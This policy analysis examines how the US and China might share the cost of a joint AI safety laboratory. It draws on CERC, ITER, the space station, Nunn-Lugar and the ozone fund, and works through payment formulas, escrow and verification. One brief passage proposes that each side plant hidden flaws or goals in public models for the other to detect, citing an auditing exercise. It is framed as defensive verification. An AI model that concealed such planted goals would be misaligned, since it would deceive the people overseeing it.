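CERC ended quietly while Joe Biden was president. The U.S. Department of Energy now lists its protocol as "Expired", without a date. The protocol may have expired without anyone deciding to end it. After its first ten years, it renewed automatically every five years, but only while the 1979 science agreement between the two countries remained in force. The second renewal was due in November 2024, when that agreement had temporarily lapsed.

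CERC is the best evidence that the United States and China can agree on equal shares, but the programme was small and fairly harmless. Both countries' planned spending over five years, including the companies' half, came to 15 percent of the cost of the smaller AI safety laboratory and 3 percent of the cost of the larger one. With so little at stake, neither government had much reason to cheat, or to save the programme when it faded.

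### ITER

ITER is an experiment to test whether nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could be a practical source of energy. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea when they met in Geneva in 1985. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan began designing the reactor together in 1988.

The United States withdrew in 1998, when Congress stopped paying after the expected cost had reached about $10 billion. The other members carried on and redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much. In January 2003 George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin, and China joined the negotiations at almost the same time. South Korea and India followed, and the seven members signed an agreement in November 2006.

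Europe, as the host, pays five elevenths of the construction cost, and each of the other six members pays one eleventh. About 90 percent of the contributions are in kind, mostly parts for the reactor. China makes supports and correction coils for the magnets, and the United States makes the central magnet. Members receive a credit for each part they make, at a value they agreed in advance. If a part costs more than expected, the member making it pays the difference and gets no extra credit.

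This arrangement protects ITER's members from one another's bad estimates and lets each spend the money on its own industry. But a member doesn't have to publish what its parts cost, so nobody knows the total. In 2018 an American energy official put it at $65 billion. ITER's managers rejected that figure and stood by an estimate of about $22 billion.

Parts from different countries also have to fit together. Sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel arrived slightly out of shape, so workers couldn't weld them as planned, and cooling pipes on another component cracked. Repairs took years. In 2006 the members hoped to build the machine for about €5 billion and start it in 2016. In 2024 the managers scheduled the start of research for 2034 and full fusion experiments for 2039. They also asked for another €5 billion on top of a budget that had already roughly quadrupled.

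The American share of the cost grew similarly. Congressional auditors reported in 2014 that the Energy Department expected to spend about $4.1 billion, almost $3 billion more than it had estimated in 2006. Congress was still an unreliable partner after the United States returned to the project. For fiscal year 2008, the Bush administration asked for $160 million, but Congress provided about $11 million, with nothing for building parts.

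The United States nevertheless stayed in the project. Under the 2006 agreement, no member could leave for the first ten years, and any that left later would still owe its share of the construction costs. Staying was also a good bargain, because a member that pays one eleventh of the cost gets all the knowledge the project produces. For publicly funded fusion research, members must generally also let the others use the know-how built into the parts they supply. Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Europe kept accepting them while it supplied Ukraine with weapons.

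Secrecy has caused ITER less trouble than money has. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had declassified research on the type of fusion ITER uses by 1958, because it had little to do with bombs, and their scientists had been publishing for decades before ITER began. An American worried about strengthening a rival could point out that China has trained a generation of fusion engineers and is now building ambitious reactors of its own, although it would probably have built up its fusion industry without ITER.

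If an overrun on ITER's scale raised the cost of the $5 billion AI safety laboratory to $20 billion, China would no longer gain by paying for it alone, because the laboratory saves China only $18.4 billion in the worked example. This would strengthen the case for joint funding, but the United States would still gain by paying alone, because the laboratory saves it $27.5 billion.

Costs are unlikely to grow as much as ITER's did, because a laboratory of this kind would buy finished chips, while ITER's members had to invent many of their parts. Chatham House thinks an international AI body could also expand much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects, because chips and servers come in standard units.

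### The International Space Station

Russia joined the American space station in 1993, when both countries' space programmes were in trouble. That June, the House of Representatives had voted only 216 to 215 to keep the station. Russia had long experience of keeping crews in orbit but almost no money. Clinton administration officials hoped to save money and to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. They also used the offer of a partnership to persuade Russia to limit a sale of rocket technology to India.

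The United States first paid Russia $400 million, mainly for visits to the Russian station Mir and related work. It also paid for the first piece of the International Space Station, which a Russian company built and launched in 1998. The Russian government ran out of money for the next piece, the living quarters, which delayed the whole project by about two years. NASA paid Russia another $60 million for research time and storage space on the station, largely to help it finish the living quarters.

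The partners agreed that, in the long run, each would pay for its own hardware and trade services rather than send money to the others. The United States, Europe, Japan and Canada share the facilities and common running costs of their part of the station by fixed percentages, including 76.6 percent for NASA and 2.3 percent for Canada. Russia keeps the use of its own part and pays for it. In total, the United States has spent $3 billion to $4 billion a year on the station.

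Partners in the International Space Station protect their technology by sharing little more than what they need to connect their modules and run them safely. An engineer can therefore work safely beside another country's module without knowing how it was designed. Partners mark documents that contain trade secrets or fall under export controls, and the recipient may use them only for the station. An invention made in a module counts as made in the country that registered that module.

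The two halves of the station depend on each other. Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of the electricity and American gyroscopes hold it steady. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but made an exception for the station. It had little choice, because it had retired the space shuttle in 2011 and only Russian Soyuz capsules could carry astronauts to and from the station.

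Mutual dependence kept the station going, but it also gave Russia a good deal of power when it had the only spacecraft that could carry crews there, and Russia could charge accordingly. NASA's inspector general counted 70 Soyuz seats that the agency had bought for flights between 2006 and 2020, for a total of $3.9 billion. The price rose from about $21 million to more than $80 million a seat. Congress had banned buying such services from Russia because Russian companies were helping Iran, and it had to amend that law to allow the purchases.

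By the time Russia invaded Ukraine, the American company SpaceX was flying astronauts too. The head of Russia's space agency threatened to end cooperation, and his successor announced in July 2022 that Russia would leave the station after 2024. The same month, the American and Russian agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, so that every flight would have someone aboard who knew each half of the station. In 2023 Russia said it would stay until 2028. Any partner can leave with a year's notice, but if Russia had left, it would have had no working space station, and the others would have had to work out how to keep theirs in orbit.

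A joint AI laboratory would not naturally have anything like the engines and solar panels to make each country depend on the other. If China withdrew after three years, scientists from both countries could keep using the published methods and whatever they had learned. The partners might create some dependence on purpose, for example by having one country supply the computers and the other the engineers, but each would probably worry about giving its rival the power to stop the work.

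### When one side paid for both

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid much of the cost of making its former enemy's weapons safe. In 1991, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on this, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Over two decades the programme helped remove more than 7,600 nuclear warheads from service. American contractors also destroyed missiles and submarines, and improved the locks and fences around nuclear material.

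In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up a science centre in Moscow. The foreign members paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that fewer of them would be tempted to work for other governments. Russia contributed in kind, providing a building, tax exemptions and access to its institutes. The centre put money straight into scientists' bank accounts and spent over $800 million in all. A sister centre opened in Kyiv.

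Cooperation of this kind had weaknesses. In 2007, congressional auditors found that more than half of the scientists paid by a related Energy Department programme had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Russian officials also disliked letting Americans into secret sites, and the two sides argued for years over how much the visitors could see.

As in the worked example, the United States had so much to lose from a stolen warhead that it paid without waiting for a fair split. The arrangement ended mainly because Russia disliked being a recipient. President Dmitry Medvedev decided in 2010 to take Russia out of the science centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan. In 2012 Russia declined to renew the main weapons agreement in its old form, saying that it could now pay for such work itself. Most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security stopped at the end of 2014,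 after Russia annexed Crimea.

China today is far richer and prouder than Russia was in 1992, so it might object much sooner to a project that the United States paid for and ran. That risk is a better argument for a Chinese contribution than the cost of the research, because a government that pays can present itself to its own public as a partner.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, suggests the opposite. China and India were planning to make millions of refrigerators with the chemicals the treaty restricted, and they refused to join unless richer countries paid for the switch to other chemicals. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund with $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

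The fund pays the extra cost of replacing a harmful chemical, such as new equipment for a factory. Rich countries contribute according to a scale based on UN dues, and can provide up to a fifth of their share by helping a poorer country directly. A committee with seven members from donor countries and seven from recipients decides how to spend the money, and a proposal put to a vote needs a majority of each group to pass. Donors have pledged more than $4 billion since 1991, and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. China has received more than any other country.

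Payment secured participation in the Montreal Protocol, but it didn't guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical the treaty had banned worldwide since 2010, were rising again. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities closed illegal producers, and emissions fell. Researchers didn't need China's permission to take the measurements because the gas drifted abroad. A dangerous AI model inside a data centre gives off nothing comparable that other countries could measure from outside.

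For AI, this would mean sending American money to China in return for changes by Chinese developers. In the worked example, China's use of safety research is worth $13.6 billion to the United States, so a subsidy of a few billion dollars could be a bargain if it secured that use. Congress would probably disagree. Chinese companies could also easily exaggerate their safety costs, whereas the ozone fund paid for factory equipment with a known price.

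### CERN and the AI funds that exist

CERN is the model people mention most often for AI, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union became a member. Members pay in proportion to their national income. According to Chatham House, each has one vote on the governing council, and most decisions need only a simple majority. That rule couldn't settle disagreements in a project with two members, because every disagreement would end in a tie.

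The superpowers took part in CERN's work without becoming members. In 1967 CERN agreed to supply equipment for a new Soviet accelerator, and in return its scientists got to use the machine. The United States later contributed $531 million in money and equipment to CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, and its detectors. Both cases suggest that China could buy a defined role in an American laboratory without paying for half of it.

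CERN's members suspended Russia's status as an observer in March 2022 and ended their cooperation agreement with it in November 2024. Most of the same governments kept working with Russia on the space station during the war in Ukraine because the station, unlike CERN, couldn't do without Russia.

Two funds already spend joint money on AI, but the governments that pay into them are all friendly with each other. In June 2026 the United States and Japan announced a five-year, $1 billion plan, with each country paying half, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. to Collaborate on AI-Driven Scientific Development*. The plan is part of the Genesis Mission, an American programme that uses supercomputers and government data to speed up research. American national laboratories will work with Japanese institutions such as the University of Tokyo on laboratories where AI and robots run experiments by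 themselves. The two governments will also fund work on quantum technology, fusion and biotechnology.

The total equals the budget of the smaller AI safety laboratory, and the United States and Japan each contribute half. The Trump administration is evidently willing to announce equal shares in a joint programme of this size. But the plan funds science done with AI, not research on making AI safe, and one of its aims is to keep the United States and Japan ahead of China.

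The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, does pay for safety research. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from a group that included the British and Canadian governments, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for free computing time. By February 2026 the total had grown to about £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new backers. That would run the smaller laboratory for only about two months. The project is the closest thing to the common grant fund described earlier, and companies give it both cash and computing time. Neither the American nor the Chinese government was among its founders.

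### Which conditions recur

| Project | Who paid | Why they joined | How they protected secrets | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERC | The US and China equally, each at home; half from companies and other partners | Markets, facilities, climate diplomacy | Agreed plans for inventions; companies withheld know-how | Ran for about a decade, then lapsed |
| ITER | Europe 5/11, six others 1/11 each, mostly in parts | All the knowledge for a fraction of the cost | Little was secret | Large delays and overruns; the US left and returned |
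| Space station | Each partner for its own hardware, with some US payments to Russia | Money, experience, control of rocket technology | Each side shared little beyond what connections and safety required | Survived Crimea and the invasion of Ukraine |
| Nunn-Lugar and science centres | Mostly the US and its allies | Fear of loose weapons; Russia's need for money | Limited visits, with frequent disputes | Russia withdrew as it grew richer and relations soured |
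| Ozone fund | Rich countries | Payment for joining the treaty | Few state secrets involved | Nearly universal membership, with some cheating |
| CERN | Members by national income | Machines too costly for one country | Open research | Lasting, but without the superpowers as members |
| US-Japan plan | $500 million each | Faster science, a lead over China | Not yet clear | Announced June 2026 |
| Alignment Project | Britain, Canada, charities and companies | Better alignment research | Mostly publishable research | Growing, but small |

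In CERC, ITER and the space station, governments spent most of their contributions on their own scientists and industries, which made the spending easier to defend at home. When one rival did send large sums to another, it was buying something specific, such as a dismantled missile, a closed factory or a seat on a rocket. No case here involved two rivals putting billions in cash into one account and letting a joint panel spend it.

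The projects also avoided the most valuable secrets. Fusion researchers had few secrets to protect, station partners kept their designs to themselves, and companies in CERC shared know-how only when they saw a reason to. Nunn-Lugar came closest to military secrets, and arguments about access never ended. A joint AI project would probably have the least trouble with incident definitions, test software and experiments on public models, which also looked safest to share for technical reasons.

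Support from top leaders got most of these projects started, but it explains less about which ones lasted. Obama and Hu launched CERC together, and it faded when later leaders lost interest. The station lasted under leaders who could barely speak to each other, because leaving would have been expensive for both. ITER lies somewhere between. Its agreement includes an exit fee, and most of its parts are useless on their own.

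Equal payment was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The space station and ITER continue with very unequal shares, while CERC lapsed despite equal ones. Nunn-Lugar did its most important work while the United States paid for nearly everything. In these cases both sides usually contributed something, but often it was access, parts or promises rather than money.

These eight cases are too few to prove much, and they are not a representative sample. They leave out proposals that rivals discussed and dropped, so they can't show how often such projects succeed. Several also began at unusually favorable times, such as the end of the Cold War, when Russia needed money and the United States wanted better relations.

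AI also moves much faster than any of these fields. CERC's researchers took 14 months after the presidents' announcement to agree on joint plans, twice the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. ITER took 21 years from the Geneva summit to a signed agreement. A safety project on either timetable could begin with a research plan for models that nobody still used. To avoid this, it would have to start with existing people and computers, as the Alignment Project does with its grants.

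Stolen knowledge is also quicker to use in AI. A physicist who learned everything about ITER would still need a reactor and many years to make use of it, while someone who stole a model's weights would have a finished model. Officials could therefore tolerate the risk of leaks by researchers far more easily in fusion research than in a laboratory that stores private models.

Private ownership may be the greatest difference. In CERC, American companies held back most of their know-how even though their government had invited them to share it. If AI companies did the same with their models, the American and Chinese governments could pay their shares in full and researchers might still have only older or public models to study.

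## How payments could be arranged between governments that distrust each other

A contract can limit what each government loses if the other doesn't do its part, though it can't make AI companies open their models to researchers. The other government might fail to pay, pay but do careless or dishonest research, or do good research but ignore the results when it builds its own systems. Missed payments are the easiest of these failures to guard against, and ignored results are the hardest.

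### What can't be verified

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, thinks it would be impossible to check whether China kept any promise about AI. In September he contrasted this with the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, telling Fox News, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He also said China had already rejected a slowdown, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Bessent had made a similar argument on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026).

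Both men were talking about limits on AI development. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to find every large data centre and work out what its owner was training there. Sacks's objection is therefore strongest against a promise to use safety research, because a company could apply a method to the models it sells but not to a secret military one. It is much weaker against a promise to pay, since a bank can confirm a transfer within a day, and fairly weak against joint experiments, which scientists on the other side can repeat.

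Chinese commentators have a similar complaint about conduct rather than money. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked on its own companies, the Associated Press reported.

Verification isn't enough to keep an agreement in force either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up were key obstacles to extending it.

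### Dividing the bill

If the two governments agreed to spend $4 billion over five years in equal shares, each would pay $2 billion. Neither would look like the junior partner, and nobody would have to recalculate the shares when exchange rates moved. They used this rule for their Clean Energy Research Center. It would suit Bessent, who said in November that he wanted a relationship "on the basis of balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times. But China has less to lose than the United States in the worked example, so it could reasonably ask to pay less.

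The governments could instead divide the bill by national income, but they would have to agree on how to measure it. At market exchange rates, the United States would pay about 60 percent. Adjusted for China's lower prices, the Chinese economy is roughly a third larger than the American one, so China would pay more than half. The United Nations uses a compromise formula that adjusts income for debt and low income per person and caps the largest share. It assigns 22 percent of the UN's regular budget to the United States and 20 percent to China for 2025 to 2027.

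If the two governments split the bill in proportion to their countries' AI spending, the country doing the most to create the risk would pay the most. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The United States would therefore pay 92 percent, which Congress would not accept. The figures also leave out most Chinese state funding, and the formula would reward a government for hiding its spending.

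Olson and Zeckhauser proposed dividing the cost in proportion to expected benefit. But nobody can measure that benefit, and each government would have a reason to understate its own.

| Formula | US share of $4 billion | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| National income at market exchange rates | $2.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| National income adjusted for prices | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
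| In proportion to UN dues | $2.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Private AI investment in 2024 | $3.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Expected benefit in the worked example | $2.4 billion | $1.6 billion |

China's bill could range from $0.3 billion to $2.3 billion depending on the formula, and each side would argue for the formula that favoured it. Equal shares are probably best, mainly because they would be the quickest to negotiate. If China objected, the United States could make concessions in how it valued Chinese staff and equipment, which would attract less attention than announcing unequal shares.

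### Cash or equipment, one fund or two budgets

Cash is easy to count, and a project can spend it on whatever it needs, but American politicians would be very reluctant to send it to a project that China partly controls. In-kind contributions let each government spend its money at home, but the two sides must agree on what the contributions are worth. ITER's members agree on the value of each part before they build it.

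Staff would be hard to value. At the $550,000 a year assumed for the safety laboratory, $300 million pays for about 545 people. If a Chinese researcher costs half as much, the same sum pays for about 1,090. China would then have to provide twice as many people as the United States to match its spending, but could match its headcount for half the money. For chips, the fairest measure might be how long they take to finish an agreed set of experiments, because list prices would overstate the value of slow or ageing chips.

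The governments must also choose between a pooled fund and parallel budgets. A pooled fund keeps them from paying for the same work twice, but it can involve transfers to a rival, which parallel budgets avoid. The weakness of parallel budgets is that a government can count research it was going to fund anyway as part of its contribution.

To stop either government from relabelling existing spending as new, the contract could count only what each spends on AI safety above its total for the year before the contract began. China's total would be hard to establish. A pooled fund would not completely solve the problem either, because a government could pay $100 million into the fund and quietly cut $100 million from its own laboratories.

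### Neutral ground, votes and exit

A pooled fund needs somewhere to keep its money and computers. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, used OpenAI's Astra model to help draft a proposal for a permanent AI dialogue, which he then published. The dialogue would meet four times a year in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge, and could arrange joint research "where appropriate". Bishop doubted that the politics would allow it. But quarterly meetings would suit quarterly payments, since the people who could release the money would be present.

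Switzerland hosted the 2024 talks and has long experience with international laboratories. Singapore has its own AI safety researchers, many of whom work easily in both English and Chinese. The November chip rule would apply to a laboratory in either country, but it is stricter for Singapore, so Switzerland looks like a slightly easier place to set one up. China might worry that Switzerland would side with the West in a crisis, as it did when it adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022.

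To avoid tied votes, the two governments could copy the tribunal that the United States and Iran set up in The Hague in 1981 to settle financial claims after the hostage crisis. It has three American members, three Iranian members and three from other countries. A panel of nine scientists with the same balance could choose research proposals. Each government would want a veto for security reasons, but an unlimited veto would lead to deadlock again. The contract could let each side reject, say, one proposal in ten without giving reasons.

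The panel should publish the research that the pooled fund pays for, except for details that would help an attacker. Inventors could keep the rights to inventions funded by their own country's home budget, as long as the other country could use the safety methods free of charge. Companies might still keep their best work out of the project, as they did in the Clean Energy Research Center, but stricter rules would probably stop them from joining at all.

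Exit rules involve a similar compromise. Good researchers won't join if either country can leave overnight, but Congress may refuse to let the United States join if leaving is very expensive. It would be reasonable to require a country that leaves to give six months' notice and lose a deposit. The host would keep the computers, and both countries would keep whatever they had learned.

### A $4 billion contract

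With equal shares, each government pays $400 million a year. Suppose each spends $300 million of that on researchers and computers at home and puts the other $100 million into the pooled fund in four payments of $25 million. Over five years, the fund receives $1 billion, enough for the smaller safety laboratory, and each country spends $1.5 billion at home.

Under a matching clause, each government owes a payment to the fund only if the other pays too. If payments are quarterly and the United States always pays first, it loses at most $25 million if China stops paying. It would risk $100 million with annual payments and $500 million if it paid for all five years in advance. For comparison, Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) reports that Xi announced in Shenzhen $20 million for practical cooperation among Asia-Pacific countries,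 which is slightly less than one quarterly payment.

An escrow account could remove nearly all of the remaining risk. A bank in the host country would hold the first payment until the second arrived, and return it if the second didn't arrive within 30 days. The side that paid first would then lose about $83,000 in interest, at a rate of 4 percent.

The United States and Iran trusted each other even less in January 1981 than the United States and China do now, but they used an escrow account to settle the hostage crisis. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The Algerians began releasing the money once the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Iran also made a longer-term commitment in the settlement to keep at least $500 million in another account to pay American claims, but it stopped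 topping up that account in the 1990s.

### Why either side would keep paying

The escrow bank can protect the pooled fund, but it can't verify whether each country is spending $300 million a year at home. That part of the contract depends on each side believing that cheating now would hurt it later.

Suppose each country can pay c, and each payment is worth b to each country. If c is less than b, each would pay even if the other didn't. If c is more than 2b, the project isn't worth having. If c is between b and 2b, neither would pay alone, but both gain if both pay, because each spends c and receives 2b.

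A country that stops paying while the other continues receives b that year and spends nothing. If the other country then stops for good, neither gets anything afterwards. Let w be the weight a government puts on the next year compared with this one. If w is 0.8, a gain of $100 million next year is worth $80 million now. Continuing to pay is worth

(2b − c) + w(2b − c) + w²(2b − c) + … = (2b − c)/(1 − w)

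and this is at least as much as b when

w ≥ (c − b)/b

Suppose the United States and China each pay $400 million a year, each payment produces research worth $300 million to each country, and each country stops paying if the other does. Continuing to pay is then worthwhile for a government that values next year's benefits at least one third as much as this year's, which most governments could manage. If each payment produces only $220 million in value for each country, the government has to value next year's benefits at least 82% as much. The project is still worth $40 million a year to each country, but withholding its payment would leave a country $180 million better off that year.

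This condition doesn't apply in the main worked example, where the United States would pay alone. It is useful when both governments think the risk is smaller or the research less effective.

The two countries also don't have to stop paying for good after a missed payment, which could be an accident. A permanent breakdown would punish both of them. With b at $300 million, a one-year suspension is enough to deter cheating if w is at least a half. With b at $220 million, even a government with a w of 0.9 would have to expect a seven-year suspension to be deterred, and that is longer than the contract.

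How quickly cheating is discovered matters as much as patience. If discovery takes two years, w² has to meet the condition instead of w. A government with a w of 0.7 would then have an effective weight of 0.49, enough for the first case but not the second. Quarterly payments and checks raise the effective weight. A government that puts a weight of only 0.5 on the next year puts about 0.84 on the next quarter, which is just enough even when b is $220 million.

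If the contract has a fixed end, both governments might cheat in the last year because they have no future cooperation to lose. If both expect that, they have no reason to be honest in the year before either, and cooperation could fail all the way back to the first year. To prevent this, the governments could leave open the possibility of renewing the contract. Each could also leave a deposit with the bank and lose it if it cheated. For the final annual payment, the deposit would have to be at least c − b, which is $100 million in the first case and $180 million in the second. With quarterly payments, $25 million to $45 million would be enough.

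### Elections, Taiwan and the speed of AI

The weight w includes the chance that the project will still exist next year. Suppose a government would set w at 0.95 if the project were certain to continue. When b is $300 million, the government will keep paying unless it thinks the chance that something else will end the project is more than 65 percent a year. When b is $220 million, the limit is 14 percent a year, so the project needs nearly even odds of lasting all five years.

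Elections lower those odds. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the AI talks that began in Geneva in May 2024 nor the State Department post whose holder had helped lead them lasted beyond the change of American president in January 2025. A contract signed in 2027 would face the same risk in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

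A crisis over Taiwan could end the project even sooner. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled regular meetings on military safety at sea. The maritime meetings resumed only in April 2024. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to avoid a major disruption over Taiwan, Sinocism reported. A government that expects another crisis has less reason to build goodwill, because the crisis would destroy it.

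Fast AI progress can weaken or strengthen a government's reasons to keep a joint project going. If a government thinks its rival could gain a decisive lead within two years, it won't care much about a joint payment in year four. Research can also go out of date before anyone uses it. But if AI is becoming more dangerous, next year's safety research may be worth more than this year's. In a close race, fast progress seems more likely to weaken the reasons to continue than to strengthen them.

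### Checking the money

Auditors would need to see payrolls, grant records and computer logs to confirm what each country spent at home. Such access is sensitive, but the two governments have negotiated similar access before. For more than a decade, China stopped American regulators from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress then threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. In August 2022 the two governments signed an agreement, and by December the American regulator, whose inspectors worked in Hong Kong, said it had secured complete access.

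China gave way partly because its companies had a lot to lose. A safety project would have no comparable penalty, but its auditors would need to see much less. They could check a random sample of salaries and computing time without learning the purpose of any secret project.

### Checking the research

Each country's scientists should repeat some of the other's experiments on models with public weights. If they check one result in five at random, a team that has faked ten results has an 89 percent chance of being caught. If repeating an experiment costs a tenth as much as the original, these checks would cost about 2 percent of the budget, or $80 million over five years. A single faked result would still have an 80 percent chance of going undetected, so scientists should always check the most important results.

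The two sides could also test each other's methods. One side would train a public model to have a hidden flaw, and the other would try to find it with its new method. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, and three of the four teams found the hidden goal it had given the model. A method that repeatedly finds flaws planted by a rival deserves more confidence than one that works only on its inventors' own examples.

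Replication doesn't help if a country does honest work but withholds its best discovery. Mixed teams would make it harder to hide discoveries from research paid for by the pooled fund, but either country could still hide what it finds in its own research at home.

### Checking the use of the results

Developers' use of a safety method is easiest to check in released models. Americans can download and test most leading Chinese models, but the leading American ones are closed, and the Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China. A testing centre in Switzerland or Singapore could reduce this imbalance if American and Chinese companies gave it access to their models. It would run agreed tests and tell both governments which models had passed, but keep the detailed results private.

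Secrecy of this kind could help the project last. Triolo, the consultant, told VOA that whether the new incident channel lasts would depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information. The same is probably true of a testing centre, because a single leak could persuade companies to withdraw.

Models that companies and armed forces never release would remain hidden, so Sacks would still be right about them. The quarterly payments should therefore not depend on a promise that all of a country's systems use the joint research. Otherwise, either side could stop paying whenever it suspected a violation, and the other could never prove that it had complied.

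Ideas borrowed from nuclear arms control don't yet solve this problem. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, contains American proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Chinese proposals by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, reported that Sisson wanted only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

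Their report of the proposals mentions no inspectors or joint budget, and neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September. The definition might be the most useful part for a research contract. Jiang feared that the two countries would use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy, and they could just as easily disagree about what counts as safety research.

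### If Congress won't promise five years of money

Congress decides most research budgets a year at a time, and American officials may not commit money that Congress hasn't provided. A president could sign a five-year plan, but China would have good reason to doubt that the last four years would be funded.

Congress can provide money for several years at once, as it did for chip factories in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but it can also cancel money it has already approved. In July 2025 it cancelled about $9 billion, mostly for foreign aid. Chinese leaders don't face this obstacle, but they can change their plans without a public vote, so their promise to pay isn't necessarily stronger.

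The matching clause makes weak promises easier to accept, because neither government has to rely on the other for more than a quarter. The panel could also choose work that would be useful even if the project stopped early, such as a finished test or a repeated experiment.

Political delays are harder to avoid. The American budget year starts on 1 October, and Congress often hasn't passed a budget by then. Under a temporary spending law, agencies usually can't start new programmes, so the first payment would be safer in spring. Chinese officials can be slow for other reasons. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by Baptista and Chen, has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans in a crisis until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days or longer. A 60-day grace period would allow for such delays, and would also have covered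 the 43-day American government shutdown in autumn 2025.

The main drawback of short funding commitments is that good scientists won't move to Geneva for three months' pay. To reassure them, the fund could keep enough in reserve to operate for six months after a breakdown. If the two governments together pay $50 million a quarter, the reserve would need to be $100 million. Each government would then have up to $75 million tied up instead of $25 million, which still seems reasonable if it lets the fund hire people.

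### Starting small

Godek and Elmgren write in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that dialogues between the two countries can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Their model is the maritime safety meetings, though those have also had interruptions. A first stage of joint funding could follow the same advice. Each government might pay $25 million over nine months for test software and repeated experiments on public models, with no private weights and no new computers.

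Such a stage would go well beyond what the governments have agreed to so far. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the September dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no way to verify or enforce anything.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical best practices with no negotiation, and they would exclude export controls and access to American models from discussion. Their caution is reasonable, because a negotiation over money could take over talks that are useful without it. But an exchange with no obligations gives each side little evidence about whether the other keeps its promises. The governments could begin the exchange at once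 and negotiate the first $50 million separately.

Before they started, they should publish the tests that the first stage would have to pass:

| Question | Test for moving to the full contract |
|---|---|
| Did both sides pay? | Both payments arrived within the grace period, and auditors confirmed the spending |
| Was the research sound? | Each side chose ten of the other's results at random and reproduced at least eight |
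| Did anyone use it? | At least two leading developers in each country ran the agreed tests on a released model and published a summary |
| Did secrets stay secret? | Neither government found a serious leak from the project |

The numbers are debatable, but agreeing on them in advance would make it harder for either government to invent a reason to leave or to call a failure a success. The test of use is the hardest to pass because it depends on companies, but it is also the most valuable according to the calculations in the worked example.

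A government that planned to cheat could pass all four tests and wait for the larger sums. Raising the payments in steps would limit the damage. For instance, they could rise from $25 million over nine months to $100 million in the first full year, and to $400 million only after that. With each step, both sides would have more to lose by cheating and a longer record to judge each other by, but every extra step would delay the larger research programme.
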